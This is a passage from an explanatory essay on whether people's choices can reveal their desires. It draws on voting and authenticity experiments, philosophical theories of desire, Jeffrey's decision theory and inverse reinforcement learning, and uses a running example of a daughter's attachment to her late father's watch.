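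In general, if p is her chance of deciding the result, L is her loss if the tax passes, and e is the value to her of expressing support, she votes for the tax when

e > p · L.

Tyran and Wagner cite an estimate that one vote in the 2008 US presidential election had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. At those odds, the expected cost to Nora of her vote would be about a sixtieth of a cent. If every voter were like Nora, the country would pass a tax that none of them wanted, and an economist who inferred their preferences from their votes would conclude that they all wanted it.

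The inequality also suggests a way to measure e. An experimenter could keep L fixed at $10,000 and raise p until Nora changes her vote. If she switches when p reaches 1 in 10,000, e is $10,000 / 10,000, or $1. Unlike the dealer, the experimenter doesn't have to keep raising the sum of money. But e could itself change with p, because a vote that might cost Nora $10,000 may be a nobler gesture than one that almost certainly won't.

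Tyran (2002), in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, tested the low-cost theory in classrooms with 220 people. Each had about $10 and voted on whether everyone should give the money to charity. They also estimated how many of the others would approve. According to the theory, people who expect a lopsided result should approve more readily than people who expect a close one, whichever side they expect to win. Tyran found no such pattern overall. Instead, people were more likely to approve when they expected more of the others to approve.

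Tyran and Wagner interpret this as bandwagon voting, which expresses a wish to be on the winning side. If that is right, many voters voted yes to join the majority rather than to express generosity, as the researchers had assumed when designing the experiment. Alternatively, generous people may expect others to be generous too. The experiment measured people's expectations without controlling them, so it can't easily separate these explanations.

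In a 2009 experiment with 104 people, Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni directly controlled the probability that a vote would be decisive. Voters could choose an option that paid them more, choose one that was fairer and produced more money for the whole group, or abstain and save a small fee. One randomly selected vote decided the outcome, so a voter's chance of being decisive depended only on how many people voted. That chance ranged from 9% to 100%. Tyran and Wagner report that the fair option received a larger share of votes when people were less likely to be decisive.

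This supports the low-cost theory, but some of the change came from selfish voters who stopped paying to vote. Fewer than half of those who did vote chose the fair option. Drawing one vote at random also makes the person who cast it fully responsible for the outcome, which may encourage fairness in a way that a real election doesn't. Even a 9% chance of deciding the outcome is far higher than a voter's chance in a national election.

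A selfish voter whose vote hardly matters has little reason to vote carefully, so some apparent expressions of fairness may be mistakes. In a 2012 experiment, Moses Shayo and Alon Harel dealt with this by adding an option that left other people poorer and the voter no richer. A careless voter might choose it, but someone expressing fairness would not.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert later ran a version of Tyran's vote with 418 people and gave them varying information about earlier results. They found both a bandwagon effect and the effect predicted by the low-cost theory. Tyran and Wagner call the evidence for the theory mixed.

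French presidential elections provide better evidence that people vote for reasons other than the result. In some of these elections, voters in overseas territories could learn the mainland exit polls before they voted. This reduced turnout by about 11%, but many people still voted when they could no longer hope to affect the outcome. They may have wanted to support a candidate or do their civic duty, or they may have voted out of habit.

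### Originals and copies

Ana chose between two watches that looked the same, and psychologists have given children similar choices. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine, really a conjurer's cabinet, that could supposedly copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with. Most of the others wanted the original back, but they showed no such preference for their ordinary toys.

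Hood and Bloom also put a metal goblet in the machine. They told some six-year-olds that it was special because it was made of silver, and others that it had belonged to the Queen. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) reports that children often valued the original more than its copy when they were told it had belonged to the Queen, but not when they were told it was silver. A general distrust of copies would have lowered the value of the copy in both cases.

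*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which George Newman and Bloom told 180 adults one of two stories about two real paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and half that one artist had copied the other. The first group valued the paintings about equally, while the second valued the supposed original especially highly and the supposed copy especially little.

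In another experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor or a furniture maker. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand instead of using machinery, but this made far less difference to how much they valued the furniture. *Art and authenticity* (2012) concludes from five experiments, all using hypothetical scenarios, that people value an original both as a creative act and for its physical contact with the artist.

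The premium varies with the object and with who is judging it. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a perfect duplicating machine. Each person valued one object and its duplicate. The table gives the average scores out of 100, which combine the object's price, how much the person wanted to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum.

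| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The sweater's history added 50 points for Americans but only 11 for Indians, and the 11-point increase was not statistically significant. Both groups placed a similar premium on the real bone and the real moon rock, so the Indian participants didn't simply care less about authenticity. Some may not have cared about Kennedy, so Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 people and a sweater belonging to each participant's favourite living celebrity. This time Indians did value the original more than the copy, but the difference was smaller than it was for Americans.

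An economist could use these premiums to give the original and the copy separate utilities. But the price scale stopped at the original's market value, so participants could not report that an object was worth more to them than to a buyer, as Ana's watch is to her.

It is also unclear why people pay the premium. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, compared three reasons for wanting something a celebrity had owned. The object might remind people of the celebrity, sell for more, or seem to carry some trace of its owner, which they called contagion. They found that resale value mattered but contagion mattered most. Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, approved a plan to repeat two of their experiments with 1,200 people, before anyone had collected the new data. The plan also includes a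 test of whether contagion depends on a desire for physical contact.

Belief in contagion could mean several things, but research reported in PsyPost's *People generally do not believe in ability contagion* suggests that most people don't expect Serena Williams's racquet to improve a fan's tennis. *The Mind in the Object* proposes instead that people value symbolic objects as human expression in material form. Its experiments suggest that uniqueness, touch and creative performance can't fully explain this value.

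Transparent Replications' *Report #6* (2023), a replication of a study by Chen, Ruttan and Feinberg, shows how hard it is to choose between such explanations. Everyone saw the same painting but read one of several stories about it. The control group read that a talented artist had painted it in ten minutes. Other groups read that it was over 900 years old and a record of human history, that it expressed spiritual ideas from Buddhism, or both. At least 294 people in each group then rated how sacred the painting was, partly by saying whether it should be compromised for any benefit.

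On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 3.1 with the control story, 3.9 with the spiritual one, 4.7 with the historical one and 4.7 with both. The spiritual story raised the rating by itself but added almost nothing to the historical one, so their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Nine of the original study's ten findings were replicated. The exception was the claim that, of the explanations the researchers considered, the stories worked only by giving the painting a meaning for many people. In the replication, personal meaning, uniqueness and people's emotions also helped to explain the higher ratings statistically. The experiment therefore showed how much the stories raised these participants' ratings, but not what the painting had come to mean to them.

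An experimenter could take the same approach with Ana. She might value a watch her father wore every day more than one he owned but kept in a drawer, which would suggest that contact with him matters to her. If she valued both equally, the experimenter could try other stories, such as one in which he chose the watch for her. But if she is keeping the watch because of a promise to her brother, she may give the same answer every time until the experimenter thinks to ask about her brother.

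## Desires that no choice can reveal

Participants in these experiments had something to choose, rate or sell. An experimenter could offer Ana nothing similar to measure how much she cares about her father's last hours, because he has already died and her choices can't affect them. Some philosophers use desires like hers to argue that desiring something is different from being disposed to choose it. If they are right, even a complete record of Ana's choices would leave out some of what she wants.

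### Wanting without being able to act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have thoughts and emotions and care a great deal about the local weather. But they have no body parts to act with, can't even call up a thought on purpose, and know they can't change the weather. Strawson held that they could still want the sun to shine. He thought desire has more to do with being pleased or unhappy about how things turn out than with behaviour.

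A Weather Watcher never chooses anything, so every utility function fits its choices equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neurological injury might leave a person in a similar condition, so the example may be relevant to humans too.

The encyclopedia takes three other examples, involving ordinary people, from Timothy Schroeder's work. Someone might want pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. An ancient Greek mathematician who didn't know whether pi was rational could have cared a lot about the answer even though he couldn't affect it.

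In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) calls desires that we can do nothing to fulfil "helpless", such as wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date. Some helpless desires are deep, like a bereaved person's desire to have someone back. But Milligan thinks grief is a poor example of desire without any disposition to act, because grieving people do act on their desire, though not in ways that could fulfil it. A grieving daughter, for example, might talk to her father's empty chair. Milligan calls a helpless desire whimsical if the person sees no value in the thing itself and doesn't think a good life requires it. A whimsical desire need not lead even to actions like the daughter's.

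Milligan uses a story about two friends to argue that whimsical desires can be more than idle speculation. One friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is water. The other has no interest in Torter but badly wants his friend to be right, so once he has read and understood the paper, he wants Torter to be water. Milligan says this desire has "a borrowed seriousness". The second friend could help publish the paper, but he can't make its conclusion true.

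### A gift that asking would spoil

Some desires seem to rule out acting on them. Ana wants her brother to give her a photograph of their father for her birthday without being asked. If she asks, she will probably get the photograph, but not the unprompted gift she wanted. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls such desires "self-passive" and gives the example of wanting one's child to pass her exams on her own. Self-passive desires look like counterexamples to the view that desiring something involves a disposition to bring it about, since acting on that disposition would prevent the desire from being satisfied.

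Wall argues that these desires are not counterexamples, and Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker explain why in their chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). Someone who wants a committee to choose her without her help still acts on that desire. She will avoid lobbying the members, and if a well-connected uncle plans to telephone them, she will ask him not to.

Self-passive desires affect choices, but an observer can easily misread them. Suppose Ana thinks her brother has a 30% chance of giving her the photograph if she says nothing and a 90% chance if she asks. If the only outcomes are getting the photograph, with utility g, and not getting it, with utility 0, then saying nothing has an expected utility of 0.3g and asking has an expected utility of 0.9g. Her silence would be rational only if g were zero or negative, so an observer would conclude that she does not want the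 photograph.

The observer can avoid this mistake by distinguishing a photograph Ana asked for from one she didn't. If the first has utility 3 and the second 10, asking is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 and saying nothing is worth 0.3 · 10 = 3. As with the last apple, he has to think of the distinction himself, perhaps after seeing Ana stop an aunt from dropping a hint.

If Ana wants a committee to be so impressed with her that it would choose her whatever she did, holding back from lobbying would do no more to bring this about than lobbying would. This version of the committee case therefore belongs with the desires about pi and the past.

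### Are these only wishes?

Many philosophers reply that people merely wish for things they can't affect, rather than desire them. Döring and Eker propose that a person can't desire something while believing nothing she could do would help bring it about. As evidence, they point out that we can say "I wish that he were here" but not "I want that he were here". They admit, though, that a grieving person may naturally say "I want him back!"

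Lauria, in *The Logic of the Liver*, distinguishes more kinds of desire. We can wish for the impossible, but we hope only for what we are uncertain about, and we have urges only to do what we believe we can do. On this account, Ana hopes that her father's death was painless, but if she learned that it wasn't, she could only wish that it had been.

These distinctions are useful, but they don't make the desires less important to the people who have them. Suppose for one week Ana believed her prayers could reach back in time and ease her father's death. By Döring and Eker's test, she would have a desire that week and a mere wish afterwards, though she might care just as much. Or suppose visitors who could control the weather came to the Weather Watchers' planet and wanted to do the inhabitants a favour. They would have to find out whether the inhabitants preferred sun or rain, and it wouldn't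 matter whether we called that preference a desire or a wish.

### Dispositions that nothing triggers

Defenders of the link between desire and action can also reply that people with helpless desires are disposed to act on them, but that nothing ever triggers the disposition. Lauria quotes an early version of this reply from David Armstrong, who discussed the wish to have attended the first night of *Twelfth Night* in 1968. Armstrong wrote that he would have felt at least some impulse to go if he had lived in Elizabethan England and known something of Shakespeare's later reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar reply to Wall, who thinks that people can be disposed to act even on desires they could never fulfil.

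Döring and Eker extend this reply to the Weather Watchers, although they count the creatures' attitudes as wishes. Their example is Wendy, a Weather Watcher who likes snow and hates rain. If she believed that picturing snow would make it snow, and could picture things at will, she would picture snow. She would not picture rain if she believed that picturing it would make it rain. They conclude that Wendy is inclined to act in some ways and not in others, even if she could never act.

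Milligan objects that people would have far too many dispositions if anything could count as a trigger. He would be disposed to create universes, for example, because he would do so if he became a god with a taste for it. He therefore places two limits on triggers:

- **No new agents.** A trigger can't turn something into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, since it would do so if someone assembled it into an opera lover. Milligan takes this limit from Strawson.
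- **No new beliefs about ends or means.** A trigger can't change what the person believes is desirable, or which acts she believes would bring it about. Otherwise Gandhi would have been disposed to commit mass murder, since he might have tried to do so if he had come to believe it was desirable.

Under the second limit, someone who would act only if he came to believe acting would work does not yet have a disposition to act, only a disposition to acquire one.

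The Gandhi example is convincing because it involves a change in what Gandhi believes is worth doing. A change in beliefs about how to get what one wants is different. Someone who wants a mango may not know that the corner shop sells them. When he finds out, he goes there, and we would explain this by saying he wanted a mango all along. Milligan's limit implies that he was not disposed to go to the shop until he heard about it, so the limit is too strict for ordinary desires.

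Ana may well have an untriggered disposition to make her father's death painless. But to trigger and measure it, an observer would have to convince her that she could change how he died, and then see how much she would pay to do it. An observer who is unwilling to deceive her can only estimate what she would do from what he already believes about her desires. Similarly, we know that Wendy would picture snow only because Döring and Eker told us she likes it.

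### Radioman

The philosopher Warren Quinn described the opposite case in 1993. Radioman is in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, make clear that this is not a reflex. Radioman will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes they will explode. But they deny that he wants the radios on:

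1. If someone desires a thing for its own sake, she has at least some reason to bring it about.
2. Radioman has no reason to turn on radios. The thought of doing so doesn't attract him, and if he reflected on it, he would find nothing to be said for it.
3. So Radioman has no desire to turn on radios.

Atheist Ethicist (2018), a philosophy blog, quotes Michael Smith's reply that Radioman has an urge to turn on radios, which Smith counts as a desire. Ordinary speech gives Smith some support, since we say that a smoker wants a cigarette even if he no longer enjoys smoking and sees nothing good in it. Someone who agrees with Smith can reject the first premise and hold that a pointless desire gives a person no reason to act on it.

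Whoever is right, a utility function can easily represent Radioman's choices. If he would pay $1 but not $5 to reach a radio that is off, an economist can infer that turning it on is worth between $1 and $5 to him. The function may predict his behaviour perfectly. But a friend who wanted to improve his life would have no reason to buy him more radios to switch on.

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, describes a case adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Pain feels just as unpleasant to a madman as it does to us, but it motivates him to prolong it, so he keeps his hand over a flame. A utility function inferred from his choices would rank being burned above not being burned. Smithies thinks it more plausible that the madman wants the pain to stop, but that his motivation is cross-wired. If so, someone who used the function to decide what to do for him would hurt him.

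### Five theories of desire

Whether these cases involve desires depends on what desires are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories that each treat one familiar feature of desire as essential. The table applies five of them to the Weather Watchers and Radioman.

| Theory | To desire something is | Do Weather Watchers want sun? | Does Radioman want the radio on? |
|---|---|---|---|
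| Action-based | to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | Only if they can have dispositions that nothing could trigger | Yes |
| Pleasure-based | to be disposed to feel pleasure if it seems to be so, and displeasure if not | Yes | No |
| Good-based | for it to seem good to one | Yes, if sun seems good to them | No |
| Attention-based | for one's thoughts to keep returning to what counts in its favour | Yes, if their thoughts do so | No |
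| Learning-based | to use the thought of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process | Yes, if they learn in this way | Quinn's story doesn't settle it |

The action-based theory is the only one that makes it hard to say that the Weather Watchers want sun, and the only one that clearly implies that Radioman wants the radio on. Ana's desire about her father's death counts as a desire on the pleasure-based and good-based theories, and on the attention-based theory if she often thinks about it. A whim might not count on the attention-based theory, since it need not keep coming to mind.

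The theories also measure the strength of a desire differently. On the action-based theory, one desire is stronger than another if the person would act on it when she could satisfy either but not both. This gives no clear way to measure the strength of a desire that she can't satisfy by any action. A pleasure-based theory can instead use the amount of pleasure or displeasure. Smithies uses the pleasure the person takes in the imagined fulfilment of the desire, so a desire about the past can be as strong as any other.

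### Numbers for things beyond our control

As we saw, Jeffrey's decision theory can assign a number to such a desire, whatever desires turn out to be. In terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be, the desirability of a proposition X is

Des(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w),

where the sum runs over all the worlds w. P(w | X) is the probability that the person gives to w if X is true, and u(w) is the value she gives to w. Desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that X is true.

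Suppose Ana quarrelled with her father before she went abroad, and he died before they could speak again. She very much wants it to be true that he forgave her, and thinks there is a 50% chance that he did. Suppose also that we measure value in dollars, and that his forgiveness adds $20,000 to the value of a world. If everything else she cares about averages to zero, "my father forgave me" has a desirability of 20,000, and "my father did not forgive me" has a desirability of 0.

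We can compare this with "my lottery ticket has won $10,000", which is very unlikely and has nothing to do with her father. If it is true, Ana has $10,000 and still has a 50% chance of having been forgiven, so its desirability is 10,000 + 0.5 · 20,000 = 20,000. She would therefore find the two pieces of news equally welcome. Learning that he forgave her would raise the probability of forgiveness only from a half to one, so the news is worth as much to her as winning half the value of forgiveness. If we knew that she found the two equally welcome, we could infer that she values forgiveness at twice the prize, or $20,000.

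Nobody can offer Ana a choice between having been forgiven by her father and having a winning ticket. Jeffrey's theory starts from a ranking of propositions, and a ranking based only on her choices would omit "my father forgave me". To include it, we have to accept, as mentalists do, that Ana can prefer one thing to another without being able to choose between them.

Lewis (1988, 1996) raised a difficulty for the idea that we could avoid preferences by asking Ana how good she believes it would be to have been forgiven. He considered the thesis that a rational person is motivated to make something true to the extent that she believes it good, and showed that it leads to inconsistencies in a standard form of decision theory because rational people revise their beliefs and desires in different ways. Other philosophers have defended reformulated versions of the thesis.

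Jeffrey's theory assigns desirabilities only to propositions that the person thinks might be true, so it can't assign one to "I was never born." We can still give a value u(w) to a world without her. The mathematician's desire that pi be rational is harder to represent, because pi is irrational in every possible world. To give this desire a number, we would have to include impossible worlds as well.

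The desirability of a proposition may also not show what a person cares about. If Milligan's reader is certain that his friend is right exactly when Torter is water, then "my friend is right" and "Torter is water" are true in the same worlds among those he thinks possible. The two propositions therefore have the same desirability, though he wants Torter to be water only for his friend's sake.

### Why Ana's choices can't reveal the number

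We can't infer this number from Ana's choices, for the same reason that we couldn't infer how much she wants her father's death to have been painless. Write F for "my father forgave me", v for the value that its truth adds to a world, and R(a) for what an act a is worth apart from F. If the probability of F is 0.5 whatever Ana does, then

Des(a) = R(a) + 0.5v,

and v drops out of every comparison between acts. Suppose that Ana is deciding whether to visit her brother, which is worth 120 apart from F, or to stay at home, which is worth 90.

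| Value of v | Visit her brother | Stay at home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,120 | 10,090 | 30 |
| 0 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| −20,000 | −9,880 | −9,910 | 30 |

She visits her brother in all three cases, even the last, where she would rather her father had not forgiven her. So her choices don't even reveal whether she wants his forgiveness or dreads it. Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem with rewards for states that a person never reaches.

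We can't solve this problem by offering Ana gambles. A bet that pays $100 if her father forgave her is worth 0.5 · 100 = 50 to her, and the 0.5v is the same whether or not she takes it. The price she would pay for the bet shows how likely she thinks it is that he forgave her, but not how much she cares whether he did.

Watching whether she reads his diary to find out doesn't help either. Before she opens it, the possible good news and bad news must balance, so the probability of F given that she reads it is still 0.5. If she reads it, she may just be curious. Her relief or disappointment afterwards would be better evidence, but neither is a choice.

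### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that F adds the same amount v whatever else is true, which may be wrong. Ana's watch might be worth $10,000 to her if her father forgave her, but only $2,000 if he didn't, because it would remind her of the quarrel. If she thinks the two equally likely, keeping the watch is worth 0.5 · $10,000 + 0.5 · $2,000 = $6,000 to her, so she would refuse an offer of $5,000. If she learned that he had not forgiven her, she would accept it.

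An observer who saw both choices could infer that her father's forgiveness affects what the watch is worth to her, but not how much she values the forgiveness itself. If we added another $50,000 to every world in which her father forgave her, keeping the watch and selling it would each gain $25,000 before she learned the truth, so her choice would stay the same. After she learned that he had not forgiven her, the extra amount would apply to neither option. We need to assume a fixed v to speak of one value for F, but even without that assumption, her choices fail to identify how much she values F.

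The assumption that her acts are no evidence about F matters more. Ana might think that a daughter whose father forgave her is more likely to keep his watch. Suppose she puts the probability of F at 0.6 if she keeps the watch and 0.5 if she sells it. Then

Des(keep) − Des(sell) = R(keep) − R(sell) + 0.1v.

If selling would otherwise be better by $1,500 and she keeps the watch anyway, 0.1v must be at least $1,500, so v is at least $15,000. Her desire about the past has now affected a choice. But to infer this bound on v, the observer has to know how strongly she takes keeping the watch to be a sign of forgiveness. If the difference in probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same choice would show only that v is at least $5,000.

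The observer also has to know whether Ana acts on evidence of this kind. Keeping the watch can't cause her father to have forgiven her, any more than choosing athletics could give Joe a different father. A causal decision theorist would therefore use the same probability of forgiveness for both acts, and v would again cancel out. If Ana decides by Nozick's formula, the observer also needs to know how much weight she gives to evidential considerations.

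The case is different if Ana believes that she can influence the past. Milligan mentions the belief that one might do so indirectly, by praying to God. Suppose she thinks that God foresaw her prayers and may have moved her father to forgive her because of them, and that paying $300 for a memorial service would raise the probability that he did so from 0.50 to 0.51. Apart from this effect and its cost, the service doesn't matter to her. She should pay if 0.01v is more than $300, that is, if v is more than $30,000. Her belief has triggered the disposition that Armstrong had in mind, and an observer who knows what she believes can learn something about v from her choice. If he doesn't know what she believes and she declines to pay, he can't tell whether she cares too little about being forgiven or doubts that the service would help.

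## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

The dealer asked Ana for one decision at a time, but much of what she does about the watch happens over months and years. She winds it, insures it and has it repaired, and what she does now affects what she can do later. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works with long records of such behaviour.

### States, actions and rewards

IRL researchers usually model the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

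- **States** are the situations she can be in, such as "Ana has her father's watch" and "Ana has the replica".
- **Actions** are what she can do in a state, such as keeping the watch or swapping it.
- **Transition probabilities**, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They depend on the present state and action, but not on how she got there.
- **Rewards**, written r(s, a), give the value of taking action a in state s, for that period alone.
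- **The discount factor**, γ, lies between 0 and 1. A reward t periods away counts for γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and a computer searches for the policy that earns the largest discounted sum of them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the rewards from the policy.

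The long-run value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the discounted sum of rewards she can expect from s′ onwards if she continues to act well. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Ana gets a reward of 2 in every period in which she keeps the watch. Swapping it gives her a reward of 5 once, for the $500, and nothing afterwards. Keeping it forever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, and swapping it is worth 5.

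Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the current state, every action available there earns the same immediate reward, so that reward does not affect the comparison between them. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the policy is then optimal exactly when each chosen action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

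A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because it makes no action better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected to expecting such a margin. They argued that real behaviour is noisy and that the features researchers use to build a reward function inevitably miss things the person cares about.

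### Noisy rationality

Most later methods assume that people usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action rises with the exponential of its long-run value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. With two actions, someone chooses the better one 73% of the time if it is ahead by 1, and 95% of the time if it is ahead by 3. This works well enough for some large practical problems. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

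Economists had derived the same formula from a model in which people always choose the best action, but for reasons that are partly visible only to them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under standard assumptions the two models imply the same behaviour, so we can't tell from any record of actions which is right. Suppose Ana leaves the watch in a drawer once a year, on the anniversary of her quarrel with her father. If the states in an observer's model don't include the date, the model fits equally well whether he treats this as a mistake or as a choice she made for a private reason.

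If we take the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, we get

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Adding 100 to both values would leave the probabilities unchanged. Behaviour therefore fixes only the differences in Q between actions in the same state.

In principle, this lets the dealer measure how strongly Ana prefers her watch without raising his offer, since a higher offer might change what refusing means. If she refused the same $500 nine times out of ten, the gap would be log 9, or about 2.2. But with a gap of 15, she would accept about once in 3.3 million offers. After a hundred refusals in a row, he could conclude only that the gap is probably at least 3.5.

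Behaviour also can't separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise, as Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. A reward gap of 15 between two options produces the same choices in a steady person as a gap of 30 does in someone twice as erratic.

### Having the watch or giving it up

Even if the observer somehow learns every gap exactly, he can't work out the rewards. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but behaviour gives him only two differences per state, or 20 numbers, so he is one number short for each state.

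We can see what this leaves open by choosing any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and defining a new reward

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called potential shaping. Let Φ be 10 when Ana holds the watch and 0 when she has the replica. If she keeps the watch, she starts and ends the period holding it, so her reward of 2 becomes 2 + 0.9 · 10 − 10 = 1. If she swaps it, her reward of 5 becomes 5 + 0 − 10 = −5. Keeping it forever is now worth 10 and swapping it is worth −5, so the gap is still 15.

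| Φ(holding the watch) | Reward for keeping, each period | Reward for swapping, once | Value of keeping | Value of swapping | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | −5 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | −15 | 0 | −15 | 15 |

The gap remains because the added terms cancel over time. The amount Φ adds for entering a state is equal, after discounting, to the amount it subtracts in the next period. Only −Φ for the starting state is left, and it is the same for every action, much as the value of her father's forgiveness is the same whatever she chooses about visiting her brother.

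In the second row, Ana enjoys having the watch and doesn't mind the act of swapping. In the last row, having it gives her nothing, but she would hate to give it up. These are different symbolic desires, though they lead to refusing the dealer equally often. The first is the desire of a daughter who takes comfort every day in something her father wore. The second is the desire of a daughter who never looks at it but would feel like a traitor if she sold it.

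The last row also shows that a good fit can mean little. Its rewards, about 0 for keeping and −15 for swapping, are almost exactly the logarithms of Ana's choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that we can always fit behaviour perfectly by using these logarithms as the reward function. Like the utility function that gave 1 to whatever a person did, this reward function only redescribes her choices.

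Kang presents a theorem implying that shaping is the only ambiguity of this kind. If the transition probabilities, discount factor and noise are known, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by shaping with some Φ. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this for their own models in 2002, and Haoyang Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for IRL in 2021.

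For some purposes, we don't need to resolve the ambiguity. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithms of the choice probabilities are enough to calculate how much better one policy is than another from the same starting point, as long as the transition probabilities don't change. An assistant could learn that keeping the watch is 15 units better for Ana than swapping it, without identifying the reason.

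The rows' rewards can imply different choices when the world changes. Suppose a burglar will take the watch tonight unless Ana pays for a safe, and losing it leaves her with no further rewards. Under the first row's rewards, the safe protects a future worth 20, or 18 after one period's discount, so she would pay up to 18. Under the third row's, she would pay up to 9. Under the last row's, she would pay nothing, because she minds giving the watch away but doesn't mind being without it. The assistant could therefore predict all her dealings with the dealer correctly and still be unable to determine whether to buy the safe.

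### States that nobody reaches

If Ana can reach a state but avoids it, her behaviour places some limit on its value. Her refusals show that the replica and $500 can't be worth much more to her than the watch. But they don't show how she would divide that value between the money and the replica, or what she would do next.

If no action leads to a state, choices don't constrain that state's reward. For example, the reward for states in which Ana's father died without pain could be 1,000 or −1,000 without changing her policy.

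Researchers often fill such gaps with a default. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, start by assuming that a state carries no reward unless there is evidence that it does. They consider this safer than supposing that unreachable states contain incentives. This is sensible for predicting behaviour, but for Ana's desire about her father's death, the method's best estimate would stay at zero, and as uncertain as it was at the start, however long it observed her. A system that used only the best estimate would treat her as indifferent.

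### Normalisations and new environments

Economists usually deal with shaping by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance. Kang's example is a classic study of bus maintenance, in which the cost of a new engine fixes the reward for replacing the old one. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero.

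Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice can produce wrong predictions about new circumstances. Both descriptions are fair, as Ana's case shows. We can fit her behaviour by setting either the reward for swapping to zero, as in the table's second row, or the reward for keeping to zero, as in the last. But she would pay up to 13.5 for the safe in one case and nothing in the other. Zero is a reasonable guess for closing a novel but a poor one for giving up a father's watch, because she may object to the act itself.

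Another solution is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. Justin Fu and colleagues used this idea in adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from a computer's imitation of it and extracts a reward function from the classifier. Kang shows that recovering the true reward also requires every action to have only one possible outcome, the states to be suitably connected and the training to reach an exact optimum. In Ana's case, the assumption gives a single answer, which is that having her father's watch is worth about 1.67 more in each period than having the replica. But it does so by ruling out any aversion to the act of swapping.

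Observing people in more than one environment is better because the inference then relies more on evidence. Cao and colleagues proved that we can recover rewards up to a constant if we see someone act under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities. The burglar provides a second set. If Ana pays up to 18 for the safe, having the watch must be worth 20 to her, so the reward for keeping it is 2 in each period. The gap of 15 then implies that swapping it has a reward of 5.

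This calculation assumes that the rewards stay the same when the environment changes. That is often roughly true for a commuter choosing between routes. It is more doubtful for symbolic desires because, as Nozick argued, what an act stands for can depend on the alternatives. Ana might feel that leaving the watch where a burglar can take it is disloyal to her father. If so, the 18 she pays for the safe includes the value of not being careless with his things, and the observer will overestimate how much she enjoys having the watch.

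### When people make mistakes

So far, Ana has pursued her rewards well, apart from random noise. Real people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning too few steps ahead or letting an irrelevant number influence what they will pay. An observer who allows for these mistakes has to infer both what a person wants and how she turns her wants into actions.

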